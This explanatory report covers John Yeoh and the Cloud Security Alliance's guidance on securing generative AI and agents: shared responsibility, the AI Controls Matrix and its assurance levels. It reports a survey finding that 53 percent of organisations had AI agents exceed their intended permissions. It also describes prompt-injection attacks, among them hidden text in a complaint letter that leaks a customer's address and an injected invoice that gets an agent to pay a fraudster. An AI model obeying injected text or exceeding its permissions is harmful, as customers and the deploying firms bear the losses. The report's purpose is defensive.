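# John Yeoh's talks and interviews on securing generative AI and AI agents

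## John Yeoh, the Cloud Security Alliance and the public record

John Yeoh is Chief Scientific Officer of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body that writes security standards for cloud computing (software and computing power rented over the internet). CSA began working on artificial intelligence in 2023, and Yeoh has since spoken about it at conferences, in webinars and to the trade press. His main point is that a company adopting AI faces many of the same questions it faced a decade earlier when it moved to the cloud, such as who can access its data. He also argues that suppliers and customers must divide the security work between them, and that suppliers should show evidence of doing their part.

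In 2023 most of the discussion was about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images in response to a request. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT to write a polite letter to a customer who is late in paying. By 2025 attention had moved to AI agents, systems in which a model plans steps and carries them out through software tools with limited human direction. An agent dealing with the same customer might look up the invoice, write the letter, send it from the company's mailbox and set a reminder for the following week. To do that, it needs access to the company's accounts and mailbox, which the chatbot did not have.

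In auditing, a control is a specific safeguard that an organisation should have, such as a payroll system setting that lets only three named people open the salary file. Assurance is evidence that the stated controls exist and work. It can come from a self-assessment, in which the payroll manager confirms on a questionnaire that the setting is on, or from an outside auditor who logs in as someone from sales and tries to open the file.

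### Yeoh's career

*John Yeoh*, a staff biography from the Cloud Security Alliance, dates his work on the organisation's research back to 2011. He helped to start its groups on the internet of things (networked devices such as cameras and sensors), the software-defined perimeter (a way of hiding systems from people until they prove who they are) and security tools rented as a service. His listed specialities are managing risk, assessing outside suppliers, protecting data and handling security incidents. The biography lists four American universities where he studied, including MIT, but doesn't name a degree.

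The date Yeoh became Chief Scientific Officer is uncertain. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) listed him as Global Vice President of Research for its summit in April 2023, and BizTech Magazine's *RSA 2024* (2024) used the same title in May 2024. Foundry's *John Yeoh*, a speaker page for a conference in May 2026, lists him as Chief Scientific Officer. The title of a 2025 video also includes the new post, which suggests that he changed posts between May 2024 and the end of 2025. However, the organisers of an event in August 2025 still used the old title, though they may have copied an old biography. CSA's own page has "Chief Scientific Officer" at the top but further down describes what he will do as Global Vice President of Research.

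Shared Assessments, a membership body concerned with supplier risk, has two versions of his biography. *John Yeoh*, the version with the older title, lists his "next-generation" technologies as the internet of things, DevOps (the joining of software development and operations), blockchain and quantum computing. The version with the newer title adds generative AI to the front of the same list. None of the biographies mentions work on building or training models. Yeoh came to AI from cloud security and supplier risk, and his experience counts most on those subjects.

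He also sits on technology committees with several standards bodies and government agencies, including the US Federal Communications Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The biographies name the bodies but not the committees, so it is unclear whether any of this work concerns AI. According to Shared Assessments and Cybertech Israel, a security conference, he represents the United States as a delegate for cybersecurity relations with other countries. Neither names who appointed him or gives a date. The wording is nearly identical across all these pages, which suggests that Yeoh or CSA supplied it, so the claims are best read as self-description.

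### What CSA is and what it sells

CSA draws on security practitioners, trade associations, governments, and corporate and individual members. It presents itself as a meeting place for companies that sell cloud services, companies that buy them, and "the assurance industry", its term for the auditors and certifiers who check the sellers on the buyers' behalf.

The Cloud Security Alliance gets part of its income from membership. Its website also offers training courses (some for government agencies), examinations, event sponsorship and certificates for individuals. The oldest certificate is probably the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge; a newer one, Trusted AI Safety Expert, covers AI. Suppliers can list themselves in a public register called STAR, and auditors can train to assess them. Some programmes, including the directories of certified STAR auditors and of trusted cloud providers,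 are for members only.

Companies can also buy visibility from the Cloud Security Alliance. Before its annual conference, SECtember, in 2025, the alliance invited corporate members to sponsor sessions and "position your organization as a thought leader". Google sponsored the alliance's free online summit on AI agents that August. The alliance's *Agentic AI Security Summit 2025* lists a Google Cloud executive and the chief executives of two security companies, Zscaler and Qualys, among the speakers. The list of what the alliance sells doesn't show how much each product earns, so it remains unknown how income from certification compares with income from sponsorship or membership fees.

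This trade matters when weighing advice from CSA's officers. If Yeoh tells buyers to ask AI suppliers for evidence of their controls, every buyer who does so adds to the demand for CSA's products, because CSA publishes a catalogue of such controls, keeps the register in which suppliers record how they measure up, trains the auditors and examines the staff. The advice may well be right, and a person who believed it would have good reason to join CSA. But Yeoh's word alone is not enough to show that registers and audits lead to fewer breaches.

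The comparison with cloud computing also serves CSA's interests, though less obviously. If AI security is mostly cloud security with some additions, CSA's years of work on cloud controls already cover most of it. That work would be less useful if AI were a different kind of problem. This interest doesn't make the comparison wrong, since its accuracy is a technical question, but agreement from engineers with nothing to sell would be stronger evidence for it than agreement from inside CSA.

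### How the AI Safety Initiative began

CSA's work on AI started with a proposal for a single paper. In an early article for the Cloud Security Alliance, the writer called for a white paper on ChatGPT "in short order" and set out four questions for it:

- how attackers could use ChatGPT to create new or better attacks
- how defenders could use it
- how someone could attack ChatGPT itself to make it give wrong or harmful results
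- how a business could use it securely

The writer had ChatGPT produce the first draft and said "please" before each request. Only the fourth question is directly about a customer's own duties, and it is the closest to Yeoh's later talks.

By 12 April 2023, Jim Reavis, CSA's co-founder and chief executive, was promising the industry's first white paper on ChatGPT. On 24 April, at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) published *Security Implications of ChatGPT* as a release candidate and called for collaborators on a roadmap for AI. A version dated 2 August followed. The paper's credits begin with Kurt Seifried, then CSA's Chief Blockchain Officer and director of special projects, Sean Heide, a technical research director, and Vishwas Manral, the founder of a cloud and AI security start-up. CSA evidently staffed its first AI project largely with people it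 already had.

On the day of the April release, Yeoh spoke at CSA's summit on a panel called "Cloud Security Context That Makes Cents", about the trouble companies have seeing what is going on in their cloud systems. Holly Stewart of Microsoft gave the summit's special presentation on AI.

The AI Safety Initiative, CSA's standing programme of research and guidance on AI, began the same year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* describes its aim as a portfolio of best practices for "the most consequential technology ever introduced", written with governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. CSA promised to make these freely available, which somewhat reduces the conflict of interest because a company can follow the guidance without buying a certificate. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in much writing on AI, as the programme is chiefly about how organisations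 can use AI systems securely.

Yeoh does not chair the initiative. Matthew Chiodi, host of the podcast *Cloud Security Today*, introduced Caleb Sima as its chair in *The AI Episode*. Sima had been chief security officer at the share-trading company Robinhood and a vice president of information security at the data company Databricks. In August 2025, Ken Huang co-chaired the initiative's working groups and Daniele Catteddu was CSA's Chief Technology Officer. Sima, Huang and Catteddu all spoke at the same summit as Yeoh, but statements from them or from the initiative are not evidence of Yeoh's own views.

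### Yeoh's public appearances on AI

Little of what Yeoh has said about AI is available in writing. The written record contains direct quotations from one event, another writer's paraphrase of his remarks at a second, and otherwise only abstracts, programme entries and titles.

The quotations come from the RSA Conference in May 2024, where BizTech Magazine recorded about 140 words from Yeoh on what carries over from cloud security to AI. BizTech is a trade magazine with ties to CDW, which sells computer equipment and services. Its article was about the parallel between cloud security and AI security, and Akiba Saeedi of IBM made the same comparison in it. A reporter working on a different story might have kept different sentences, so the cloud comparison is prominent in Yeoh's printed words partly because of the article's angle.

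A year later, on 1 May 2025, he spoke at the same conference with Tal Skverer, who led a research team at Astrix Security. They discussed non-human identities, which are accounts or credentials that belong to software rather than to a person. Yeoh and Skverer (2025) promised survey results and a roadmap for fixing the weaknesses in the abstract of *Non-Human Identity Security Insights from 800+ Security Professionals*. Only paying or registered members of the conference library can access the talk, and Rempe (2025), in *John Yeoh @ RSAC*, only announced it to CSA's members that morning. The fullest account is *The Evolution and Governance of Non-Human Identities* by Sanchez, a member of the conference organiser's staff, who separated Yeoh's points from Skverer's fairly carefully. The link to AI comes from Sanchez, who opened with the spread of AI tools. The abstract mentions only the keys,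 tokens and service accounts that software uses to log in, so it is uncertain how much Yeoh himself said about AI that day.

Abstracts are weaker evidence because they describe a session, not what any one speaker argued. According to its abstract, *ChatGPT Security Implications*, an online panel with Yeoh, Bregg and colleagues in CSA's CloudBytes series, was to discuss ChatGPT's effect on cloud computing and security. Yeoh's fellow panellists came from the health system Corewell Health, Microsoft and a consultancy. The panel is undated, but the abstract's opening description of ChatGPT as having "recently taken the world by storm" suggests the first half of 2023.

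The latest entry is a session on 12 May 2026 at a conference run by Foundry, which publishes the security magazine *CSO*. It covered how heads of security should respond to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find previously unknown software flaws without human help. The abstract describes the model as an "inflection point" in the balance between attack and defence. This is more dramatic than anything in Yeoh's 2024 quotations, but the organisers may have written it.

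The public record is even sparser for two of the 2025 events. *Opening Remarks By John Yeoh*, an automatically compiled web page, lists the titles of videos in which he opens the August summit on AI agents and closes SECtember. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SECtember* advertised the latter as an online conference on generative and agentic AI, among other themes. The list is evidence that the recordings were posted under those titles, but not of what they contain. Opening and closing remarks also tend to be short and ceremonial. Buccigrossi, the chief technology officer of the company TCG, published five lessons from the August summit, the first of which came from a talk by Google's Christopher Porter on how state-backed hackers use AI.

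| Date | Event | Format | Yeoh's role | What survives in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably 2023 | ChatGPT Security Implications | Online panel | Panellist, with three others | Abstract and speaker list |
| May 2024 | RSA Conference, San Francisco | Conference remarks | Speaker | About 140 words of quotation in BizTech Magazine |
| 1 May 2025 | RSA Conference, session on non-human identities | Joint talk | Speaker, with Tal Skverer | Abstract; paraphrase by Sanchez |
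| 2025 | Third Party Risk Management Conference | Conference session | Speaker | Programme entry |
| 19 August 2025 | Agentic AI Security Summit | Online summit | Opening remarks | Event listing; video title |
| 2025 | SECtember | Online conference | Closing remarks, "Turning Insights into Action" | Video title |
| 12 May 2026 | CSO Cybersecurity Awards & Conference | 45-minute session | Speaker | Title and abstract from Foundry |

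Some of Yeoh's other appearances may also be relevant. The title of a 2025 video, "Agents of Cloud Security", could refer to software agents or to people. In 2024 he gave welcome addresses at two Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) summits, one on cloud threats and one on "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every access request, even from inside the network. The archive of summit talks in CSA's *Event Presentations* lists nothing under his name, but it includes two welcome addresses with no speaker given. One of these is from an AI summit that CSA held during the RSA Conference in May 2024, the same week as his remarks in BizTech.

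## What carries over from cloud security to AI, and who is responsible

The online panel "ChatGPT Security Implications" is probably the earliest event on generative AI that lists Yeoh as a speaker. In the abstract, Yeoh and colleagues said that ChatGPT seemed to make school and coding projects quicker, but the rest of the abstract is too general to show what any of the four panellists thought.

The Cloud Security Alliance's paper of similar name, *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, is more specific, but Yeoh is not among the nine people credited for the final version. They include an Eric E. Cohen, who is probably the Eric Cohen who sat on the panel. Reavis (2023) had set out the paper's four questions that January in *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity*.

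The trade site RCPmag (2023) reported that the paper covers how ChatGPT can help attackers with phishing, reconnaissance and enumeration (listing the accounts and machines on a network before breaking in). The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also identified over a dozen uses for defenders. The comparison with cloud computing applies mainly to using ChatGPT securely, because a business that uses it is putting its data into somebody else's computer system. Reavis predicted in CSA's announcement of the draft that April that "market adoption of AI will parallel cloud adoption trends" and that companies would mostly get AI through the cloud. He added that a typical company already had to check a handful of infrastructure suppliers and thousands of software suppliers, and that the software suppliers caused more trouble.

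### The argument from cloud computing

Yeoh made the comparison himself in his May 2024 RSA Conference session, "What Cloud Has Taught about Securing AI in the Future". His quotations in BizTech Magazine probably come from that session, although the magazine didn't name it. The conference agenda also lists him on a panel that week about building generative AI into cloud security products.

Yeoh said that people who secure cloud systems ask about network access, data control and configuration, and that they would ask "a lot of the same questions" about AI. He gave access and data as examples. On access, he said that an organisation has 10 or 20 machine identities, also called non-human identities, for every human, and that the number was growing. A bank's chatbot, for instance, needs its own login to the system that holds customers' accounts, and someone has to decide what that login can open.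 On data, he expected companies to take a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, and train it on their own records. They would then have to control "what goes in and what goes out".

These remarks are too short to make a complete argument. A reconstruction, which borrows from his colleagues where his own words run out, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most organisations will rent AI from a supplier, as they came to rent computing.
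2. Organisations managed the risks of cloud computing by dividing duties between supplier and customer, agreeing on common controls and having outsiders check them.
3. AI services resemble cloud services in the ways that matter for security.
4. Organisations should therefore start from the methods of cloud security when they secure AI.

Only the third premise is clearly Yeoh's. Reavis supplied the first in 2023, and the second describes what CSA has worked on since it began. Yeoh also went further than the conclusion when he argued, in BizTech's paraphrase, that AI adds "new wrinkles" but doesn't really change what security staff need to monitor. This is a stronger claim because a company could start from cloud methods, as the conclusion recommends, and still find that it needed to monitor many new things.

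The premise about renting looks mostly sound. Manral (2023), in *Generative AI*, a post on CSA's blog, called the cloud "the backbone of the Generative AI platform" and noted that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already offering AI through it. Some companies download a model and run it themselves, but often on rented machines. Yeoh's own example, in which a company trains a model on its own records, also differs from simply renting a finished product. The customer's share of the security work differs in each arrangement.

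### How shared responsibility works

Before cloud computing, a company was responsible for its whole computer system. *Understanding the Shared Responsibilities Model in Cloud Services* (Sisodia and Khan, 2022) describes how companies ran machines on their own premises or leased them. They also hired contractors for jobs such as collecting backup tapes. A company that rents cloud services has no access to part of the system, so it can't secure that part.

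Shared responsibility is the division of security duties between the supplier of a hosted service and its customer, in which each secures the parts it controls. The security analyst Rich Mogull (2024), in *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, compares the boundary to a waterline. Below it the supplier keeps the service itself secure, and above it the customer answers for how it sets up and uses the service. The height of the line depends on what the customer rents:

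- With rented infrastructure, the supplier looks after the buildings, machines and network. The customer installs and updates the operating system and everything that runs on it.
- With a platform, the supplier also runs the operating system and the tools for building applications. The customer secures the application that it builds.
- With finished software, such as web-based email, the supplier runs the application too. The customer still decides who gets an account, what data goes in and which settings to use.

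According to ISACA's *Cloud Security Breaches*, the division of responsibility caused little argument around 2006, when cloud computing mostly meant renting virtual machines and the industry already knew who looked after what. The division became harder to follow as the services grew more complex.

Manral applied the three forms to generative AI in July 2023. In his scheme, a customer on rented infrastructure picks a model, trains it on its own data and does all the filtering. On a platform, the customer's application calls a model that the supplier hosts and secures. With finished software, such as the AI features in Microsoft 365, the customer never deals with the model. He offered this as early terminology and asked readers for comments.

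### A bank's chatbot, hosted and self-run

Suppose a bank builds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts. At first the chatbot uses a model that a supplier hosts. A year later the bank downloads a different model and runs it on rented machines. The division of duties below mostly follows the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group separate from CSA. The row on harmful answers goes beyond CoSAI's framework and is based partly on a court case.

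| Part of the chatbot | Supplier hosts the model | Bank downloads and runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Supplier secures and documents it; bank evaluates and chooses it | Bank answers for choosing it, deploying it and making it safe; the maker's duties vary |
| Filters on questions and answers | Supplier provides basic filters; bank adds its own | Bank; the maker answers only for safeguards built into the model |
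| Instructions on how to behave | Bank | Bank |
| Retrieved documents, such as fee schedules | Shared: supplier provides encryption and login systems, bank governs the contents | Bank |
| User access | Supplier provides the login tools; bank decides who can see what | Bank; the infrastructure supplier protects access to its own systems |
| Harmful answers | Bank answers to its customer; it may have a claim on the supplier under the contract | Bank answers to its customer; any claim on the maker depends on the licence |

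The bank is responsible to its customer for a harmful answer, even if a supplier made the model. In a Canadian case that CoSAI cites, an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. A bank whose chatbot misquotes a mortgage rate might be treated similarly. CoSAI leaves contracts and the law to determine who finally bears the cost. But SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, argued in September 2026 that once AI systems act for themselves, a framework must also settle "who pays when it goes wrong".

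CoSAI also works through a case in which an attacker gets past a chatbot's filters and obtains personal details from a connected database. The model's maker is responsible for how easily the model can be manipulated and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform supplier must keep its clients' systems separate so that the damage doesn't spread between them. The application's developer is responsible for the filters and for limiting what the chatbot can access. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data, decided which data the chatbot could use, and prepared an incident plan. Our bank is both developer and deployer, so it is responsible for most of this work even though the supplier hosts the model.

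The frameworks divide responsibility less clearly than the table suggests. CoSAI says every component should have exactly one accountable party, yet it marks retrieved documents on a platform as "shared". CoSAI and Manral also seem to disagree about finished software. CoSAI makes the supplier responsible for the safety systems, while Manral assigned much of the filtering to the "AI service user". It is unclear whether he meant the firm that sells the software or the firm that buys it. A bank would be unwise to rely on either document without writing the division of responsibility into its contract.

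### Why customers misread the division

Dividing the duties did not by itself make cloud customers safe. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google, repeated to SiliconANGLE (2024) a line he said every analyst knew, that the cloud is secure but customers don't use it securely, and that most breaches are the customer's fault. The Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2024) credits a version of the line to Jay Heiser in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

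In *Celebrating 15 Years of Leadership in Cloud Security*, an ITSPmagazine podcast interview from shortly before the 2024 RSA Conference, CSA's president, Illena Armstrong, described a recent US government exercise about attacks on cloud services. Some participants came away realising that they needed to understand shared responsibility better. Companies were also adopting AI in the same hurried way they had adopted the cloud. In a survey of more than 2,300 executives by IBM and Amazon's cloud business, reported by BizTech, 82 percent said that secure and trustworthy AI was essential to their success, but only 24 percent of current generative AI projects had security measures. Both companies sell such measures, so they had a reason to publicise the gap.

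Mogull criticizes the model for letting suppliers blame customers for mistakes that the suppliers could have made harder to commit. His main example is the Capital One break-in, in which a former Amazon employee used well-known techniques against the American bank's systems on Amazon's cloud. He holds Amazon partly responsible because it later added safeguards, such as one that blocks public access to stored files, that would have reduced or removed the risk. In another of his examples, some customers of the data company Snowflake lost data in 2024 after protecting their accounts with only a single login check. Mogull thinks Snowflake had done nothing wrong, but it still appeared in the headlines. He expected this kind of publicity to push suppliers towards safer default settings and cheaper security features.

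In Google's alternative, which it calls "shared fate", the supplier treats the customer's security as partly its own problem and helps with it, for example through safe defaults. The Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2023) contrasted the term with "shared" and "separated" responsibility in an October episode. Chuvakin described a similar aim to SiliconANGLE, saying he wanted something that "improves the client side of the shared responsibility matrix, not just ours". For the bank, shared fate might mean a hosted chatbot service that arrives with its filters switched on and no access to account data until someone at the bank grants it.

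One reply to this objection is to keep the division of responsibility but expect more of the supplier. Mogull and Google make this reply, and Yeoh's printed remarks contain nothing like it. It has since gained a supporter inside CSA, as RSA Conference's *Rich Mogull* lists Mogull as the alliance's Chief Analyst and the main author of its latest security guidance. In the abstract of their talk *The Coming Cloudpocolypse*, Mogull and Farris (2025) promised to explore how cloud suppliers "will grudgingly evolve". The second premise therefore needs amending, since cloud computing became safer partly because suppliers took on work that the division had left to their customers.

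### Prompt injection and other differences

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants an instruction in text that a model will read, and the model follows it. The attacker can type the instruction directly. CoSAI cites a customer who manipulated a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. In the indirect form, the instruction is in a document or web page that the model reads during another task. For example, someone might send the bank a letter of complaint and hide an instruction in white text to make the chatbot include another customer's address in its reply.

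Reavis wrote in January 2023 that the examples he had seen reminded him of SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The two attacks look alike, but the usual remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over. Programmers send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one sequence of words, and can't reliably keep them apart. CoSAI's *The AI Security Wake Up Call* makes the same point about untrusted input, which an AI system processes "as both data and instructions". Mogull also discussed it with Snyder in the podcast interview *Rich Mogull of Cloud Security Alliance*.

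CoSAI recommends limiting what the chatbot can reach. If its login opens only the signed-in customer's account, an attacker who takes control of the conversation has little to steal. This is ordinary access control, which cloud customers already use. It fits what Yeoh said about access and data, although BizTech didn't quote him on prompt injection. It reduces the damage but doesn't stop the attack, and it works better for a chatbot that looks up balances than for a system with permission to move money.

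Another difference is that a model can give different answers to the same question. In cloud security, an auditor can check that a storage folder is private and expect it to stay private until someone changes the setting. A chatbot that refuses to reveal an address on Monday may reveal it on Tuesday to someone who words the request differently. CoSAI therefore asks for evidence of behaviour as well as settings, including logs and the results of simulated attacks. A bank could put the same forbidden request to its chatbot in a thousand different wordings and count the failures. This seems workable, but the result is a failure rate rather than the cloud auditor's yes or no, so someone at the bank has to decide what rate is acceptable. Having to measure a failure rate also weakens Yeoh's claim that security staff have nothing really new to monitor.

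Customers also can't inspect how a supplier trained its model. Most cloud customers never saw the inside of a data centre either, and relied on outside checks. In April 2023 Reavis proposed extending CSA's controls and certificates to AI for much the same purpose. CoSAI suggests that customers ask a model's maker for documents on its training data, tests for bias and results of simulated attacks. These would help, but auditing a model is harder than inspecting a data centre, because nobody can yet tell from a finished model everything it learned in training.

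Downloading the model doesn't solve this, because the bank usually receives the finished model without its training data. Even so, CoSAI gives a customer who runs its own model "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior", and Manral expected such a customer to validate where the training data came from. The bank can do this for any records it adds itself, but it would also be accountable for original training data that it can't check.

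### Yeoh's version and his colleagues'

In their 2024 interview, Reavis and Armstrong made a broader comparison than Yeoh did. Reavis recalled an article that likened computing to electricity. Early factories generated their own power, and some had a vice president of electricity, until they could buy it from the grid. He thought cloud computing had become like the grid, a means of delivering later technologies, including generative AI. Armstrong said the spread of cloud services had sped up the adoption of generative AI, and that companies now needed assurance that their cloud suppliers were meeting their obligations. Both were describing how the market had developed, and neither listed the security questions that AI and cloud computing share.

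Yeoh's list of access, data and configuration applies well to a real system such as a bank's chatbot, because the bank has to settle all three whichever model it uses. The list covers less of the model's own behavior, which is where prompt injection and varying answers cause trouble.

Shared responsibility is better described as CSA's position than as Yeoh's alone, since he doesn't mention it in the quotes BizTech printed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) listed the division of duties between AI suppliers and their customers among the topics for its May 2024 summit. *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, a CSA paper from the same week, includes an "AI Shared Responsibility Model" among its key takeaways. Marina Bregkou, a CSA analyst who had worked on the ChatGPT paper, later wrote in Cyber Defense Magazine (2025) that responsible AI in the cloud has to align with shared responsibility.

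The point about machine identities is the one most likely to be Yeoh's own. Neither Reavis nor Armstrong raised it in the interview, and Yeoh returned to the subject at the RSA Conference a year later.

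## Checking AI suppliers and limiting AI agents

In 2025 Yeoh and a CSA colleague, Troy Leach, spoke about AI suppliers at the Third Party Risk Management Conference. Third-party risk is the risk that an organisation takes on through its suppliers and their suppliers. For instance, a bank that buys a chatbot from a small software firm also depends on the company that supplies the firm's model.

Rempe (2025), in *2025 Third Party Risk Management Conference*, announced the session on 18 March as "Guiding GenAI Technology Providers Using CSA AI Controls Framework". Rempe addressed companies that use these providers, although the title suggests advice for the providers themselves, and asked how a company could make sure that its technology partners protected it and its customers' privacy. The session would cover best practices from the framework and how to build "effective guardrails". CSA didn't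 release its AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of controls for AI systems, until July, so Yeoh and Leach probably presented a draft. There seems to be no published account of what either of them said.

### How the AI Controls Matrix works

The AICM extends CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix. The first edition had 243 controls in 18 domains, which are subject headings such as data security, human resources and logging. The current edition, version 1.1, came out in mid-2026 and has 247, also in 18 domains. Bregkou (2026) writes in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* that this edition contains everything in the latest cloud matrix. Seventeen of its domains come from the cloud matrix, one of them renamed.

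The only wholly new domain is Model Security. Its 13 controls cover topics such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists this domain among the changes in version 1.1, but it was already in the first edition. Other controls written for AI, including one on prompt injection, are in the older domains. The large overlap with cloud security fits Yeoh's comparison but is weak evidence for it, because CSA made the AICM by adding to a cloud catalogue.

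Each control has five labels, which the security company Tripwire described when the first edition came out:

- whether the control is for AI, for cloud computing or for both
- which party has to carry it out
- which part of the system it protects, from the physical machines up to the data
- when it applies, from preparing the system to retiring it
- which of nine threats it addresses, such as model theft or data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from)

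The second label puts shared responsibility into practice. Version 1.1 has guidance for five parties: the company that makes the model, the cloud company that hosts it, the company that builds the application, the customer, and the "orchestrated service provider", which connects models to data and other software. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a practitioner's review of the first edition, notes that one party is responsible for some controls and several parties share others.

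A supplier first decides which of its AI systems to assess. It then selects the controls that apply to its role, puts them in place and answers a questionnaire, which now has 320 questions. Customers can also ask a supplier the same questions themselves. Because the supplier chooses which controls apply, customers would do well to start with the ones it left out.

The results can go into STAR for AI, CSA's public register. At Level 1 the supplier submits its own answers, and at Level 2 an outside auditor has checked the supplier against the controls. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had submitted entries, and that Microsoft and Zendesk had reached Level 2. A company that isn't ready for either level can sign CSA's voluntary AI Trustworthy Pledge and receive a digital badge. The badge is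 a statement of intent, so it gives a customer less information than a Level 1 entry.

Bregkou also compares the AICM with other frameworks. She finds a full match for 85 percent of its controls in a German government catalogue for AI cloud services, 59 percent in ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and 20 percent in the EU's AI Act. A supplier with an ISO certificate can use the comparison to see what work remains. But the percentages measure how much of the AICM the other documents cover, not the reverse, so a supplier could meet all 247 controls and still break the AI Act.

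### From a control to the evidence for it

Control A&A-02, "Independent Assessments", calls for an independent audit every year against relevant standards, according to Tripwire's summary. It applies to all the main kinds of supplier at every stage of a system's life.

Suppose the bank's chatbot supplier wants to show that it meets this control. For Level 1, it answers the matching part of the questionnaire, perhaps by naming its auditor and the date of the last audit, and nobody outside the company has to confirm the answer.

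For Level 2, an auditor needs proof. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) gives auditors directions for each of the 243 controls in the first edition. For this control, sensible evidence would include the last two annual reports, a contract showing that whoever wrote them had no stake in the firm, and a list of the systems they examined. A report that covers only the firm's office network shouldn't pass, because the control also covers the data that the chatbot uses.

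The bank may learn little about the chatbot's safety even from good evidence for A&A-02. As Tripwire summarises it, the control requires an audit but not a clean result, so a firm could pass even if the audit found many serious faults. The bank would have to read the audit report. The control on prompt injection is more relevant to the bank's concern but harder to audit, because two competent auditors could try different attacks on the same chatbot and find different failure rates.

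### Paperwork or a common standard

A buyer could fairly criticise Level 1 for mostly measuring how well suppliers fill in questionnaires, since they assess themselves. CSA also earns money from certification.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has conceded part of the criticism. In *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), an article announcing additional controls for the most dangerous AI systems, it wrote that many existing controls are "too abstract to validate" and "too static to capture runtime behavior", meaning what a system does while running. It was writing about traditional risk frameworks in general, but the AICM took most of its domains from one of them.

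Without a common standard, a supplier with 500 business customers might receive 500 different questionnaires, and each customer would see only the answers to its own. With a public register, the supplier answers once, customers can compare it with its competitors, and a former employee who knows that an answer is false can point it out. Resilient Cyber praised the AICM for giving assessors a "repeatable and scalable" way to measure how securely organisations use AI, although its review was based on reading the documents, not on using them in an audit.

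This seems a good argument for shared questions and public answers, but it is a weaker one for CSA's certificate, since another body could run the register and customers can use the AICM's questions for free. To justify the certificate, CSA would need to show that suppliers at Level 2 have fewer breaches than similar uncertified suppliers. Two companies are known to have reached Level 2 by May 2026, so it is too early to make that comparison.

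### What survives of Yeoh's 2025 talks on agents

Yeoh's opening remarks at the Agentic AI Security Summit in August 2025, his closing remarks at SECtember and the video "Agents of Cloud Security" seem to exist only as recordings, with no transcript or write-up.

The only clue to the video's content on the web page *Opening Remarks By John Yeoh* is the phrase "Inside the AICM: How CSA Builds the Tools to Secure AI", which follows the title. If the phrase describes the same video, Yeoh was talking about the controls catalogue, and the "agents" were probably CSA's staff. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, held an event in San Francisco, and its listing, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Agentic AI*, names Yeoh among five speakers but doesn't record what he said.

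The fullest account of the August summit, by Buccigrossi, doesn't mention Yeoh. Its most relevant points come from Asaf Ahmad of the industrial company Schneider Electric, who said login systems designed for people don't suit agents and recommended giving an agent access only when it needs it. Speakers from CSA and the security company Netskope also recommended keeping agents' access to a minimum, but Buccigrossi doesn't name the CSA speaker. Yeoh's own closest published comment is his 2024 remark about machine identities, which applies to agents because each one needs a login.

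### An agent that approves invoices

In *The hidden risk of AI autonomy*, Yeoh's colleague Reavis (2026) describes an imaginary fraud. A manager gets a text message confirming a huge payment to a company she has never heard of. An attacker had worked out how to ask her own company's AI agent for the payment, and the records show that the agent, not the finance department, authorised it.

Suppose a furniture maker buys an agent of this kind. It reads invoices as they arrive by email, compares each one with the original order and tells the payment system to pay. The furniture maker can check the supplier before it buys, and it can limit what the agent does afterwards. The two precautions deal with different problems:

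| What goes wrong | What a check before purchase can establish | What limits on the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown company sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay it | How often the agent obeyed such instructions in the supplier's tests | Block the payment, if the agent can pay only companies on an approved list |
| A timber merchant's invoice arrives with a fraudster's bank details | Whether the supplier tested the agent against this fraud | Block the payment, if only a person can change bank details |
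| A fraudster takes over the merchant's own systems and bank account, then sends many small invoices | Very little | Cap the day's losses; the log may reveal the pattern |
| The supplier updates the model, and the agent becomes less careful | Whether the supplier promises to announce updates | Show a rise in approvals in the log, if someone looks |
| One of the supplier's employees copies the furniture maker's invoices | Whether the supplier restricts and records its staff's access | Nothing, once the supplier has the invoices |

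The furniture maker should set these limits in the payment system, not in the agent's instructions, because a hidden sentence in an invoice might cause the agent to ignore its instructions. If the payment system lets the agent approve up to $2,000 per invoice and $10,000 per day, a fraudster who controls the agent completely can take at most $10,000 a day until someone notices.

The log should include both the text the agent read and the payment it approved. Otherwise an investigator, like the manager in Reavis's story, would find only that the agent approved the payment.

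Invoices above $2,000 would go to a person. This works if the person has time to look up the order or phone the timber merchant, but someone who gets 300 requests a day will probably start approving them without checking. The furniture maker has to set the threshold high enough that the person can check each invoice properly.

CSA has started to work on limits like these through the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit it set up for its AI work. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reported that the company Vanta had given the foundation a specification for controlling agents' actions as they happen, and that the foundation had agreed to take over a framework that applies zero trust to agents. The report doesn't mention Yeoh in connection with either.

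### How often agents exceed their permissions

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (April 2026) reports that 53 percent of organisations surveyed had had agents exceed their intended permissions. In the past year, 47 percent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent.

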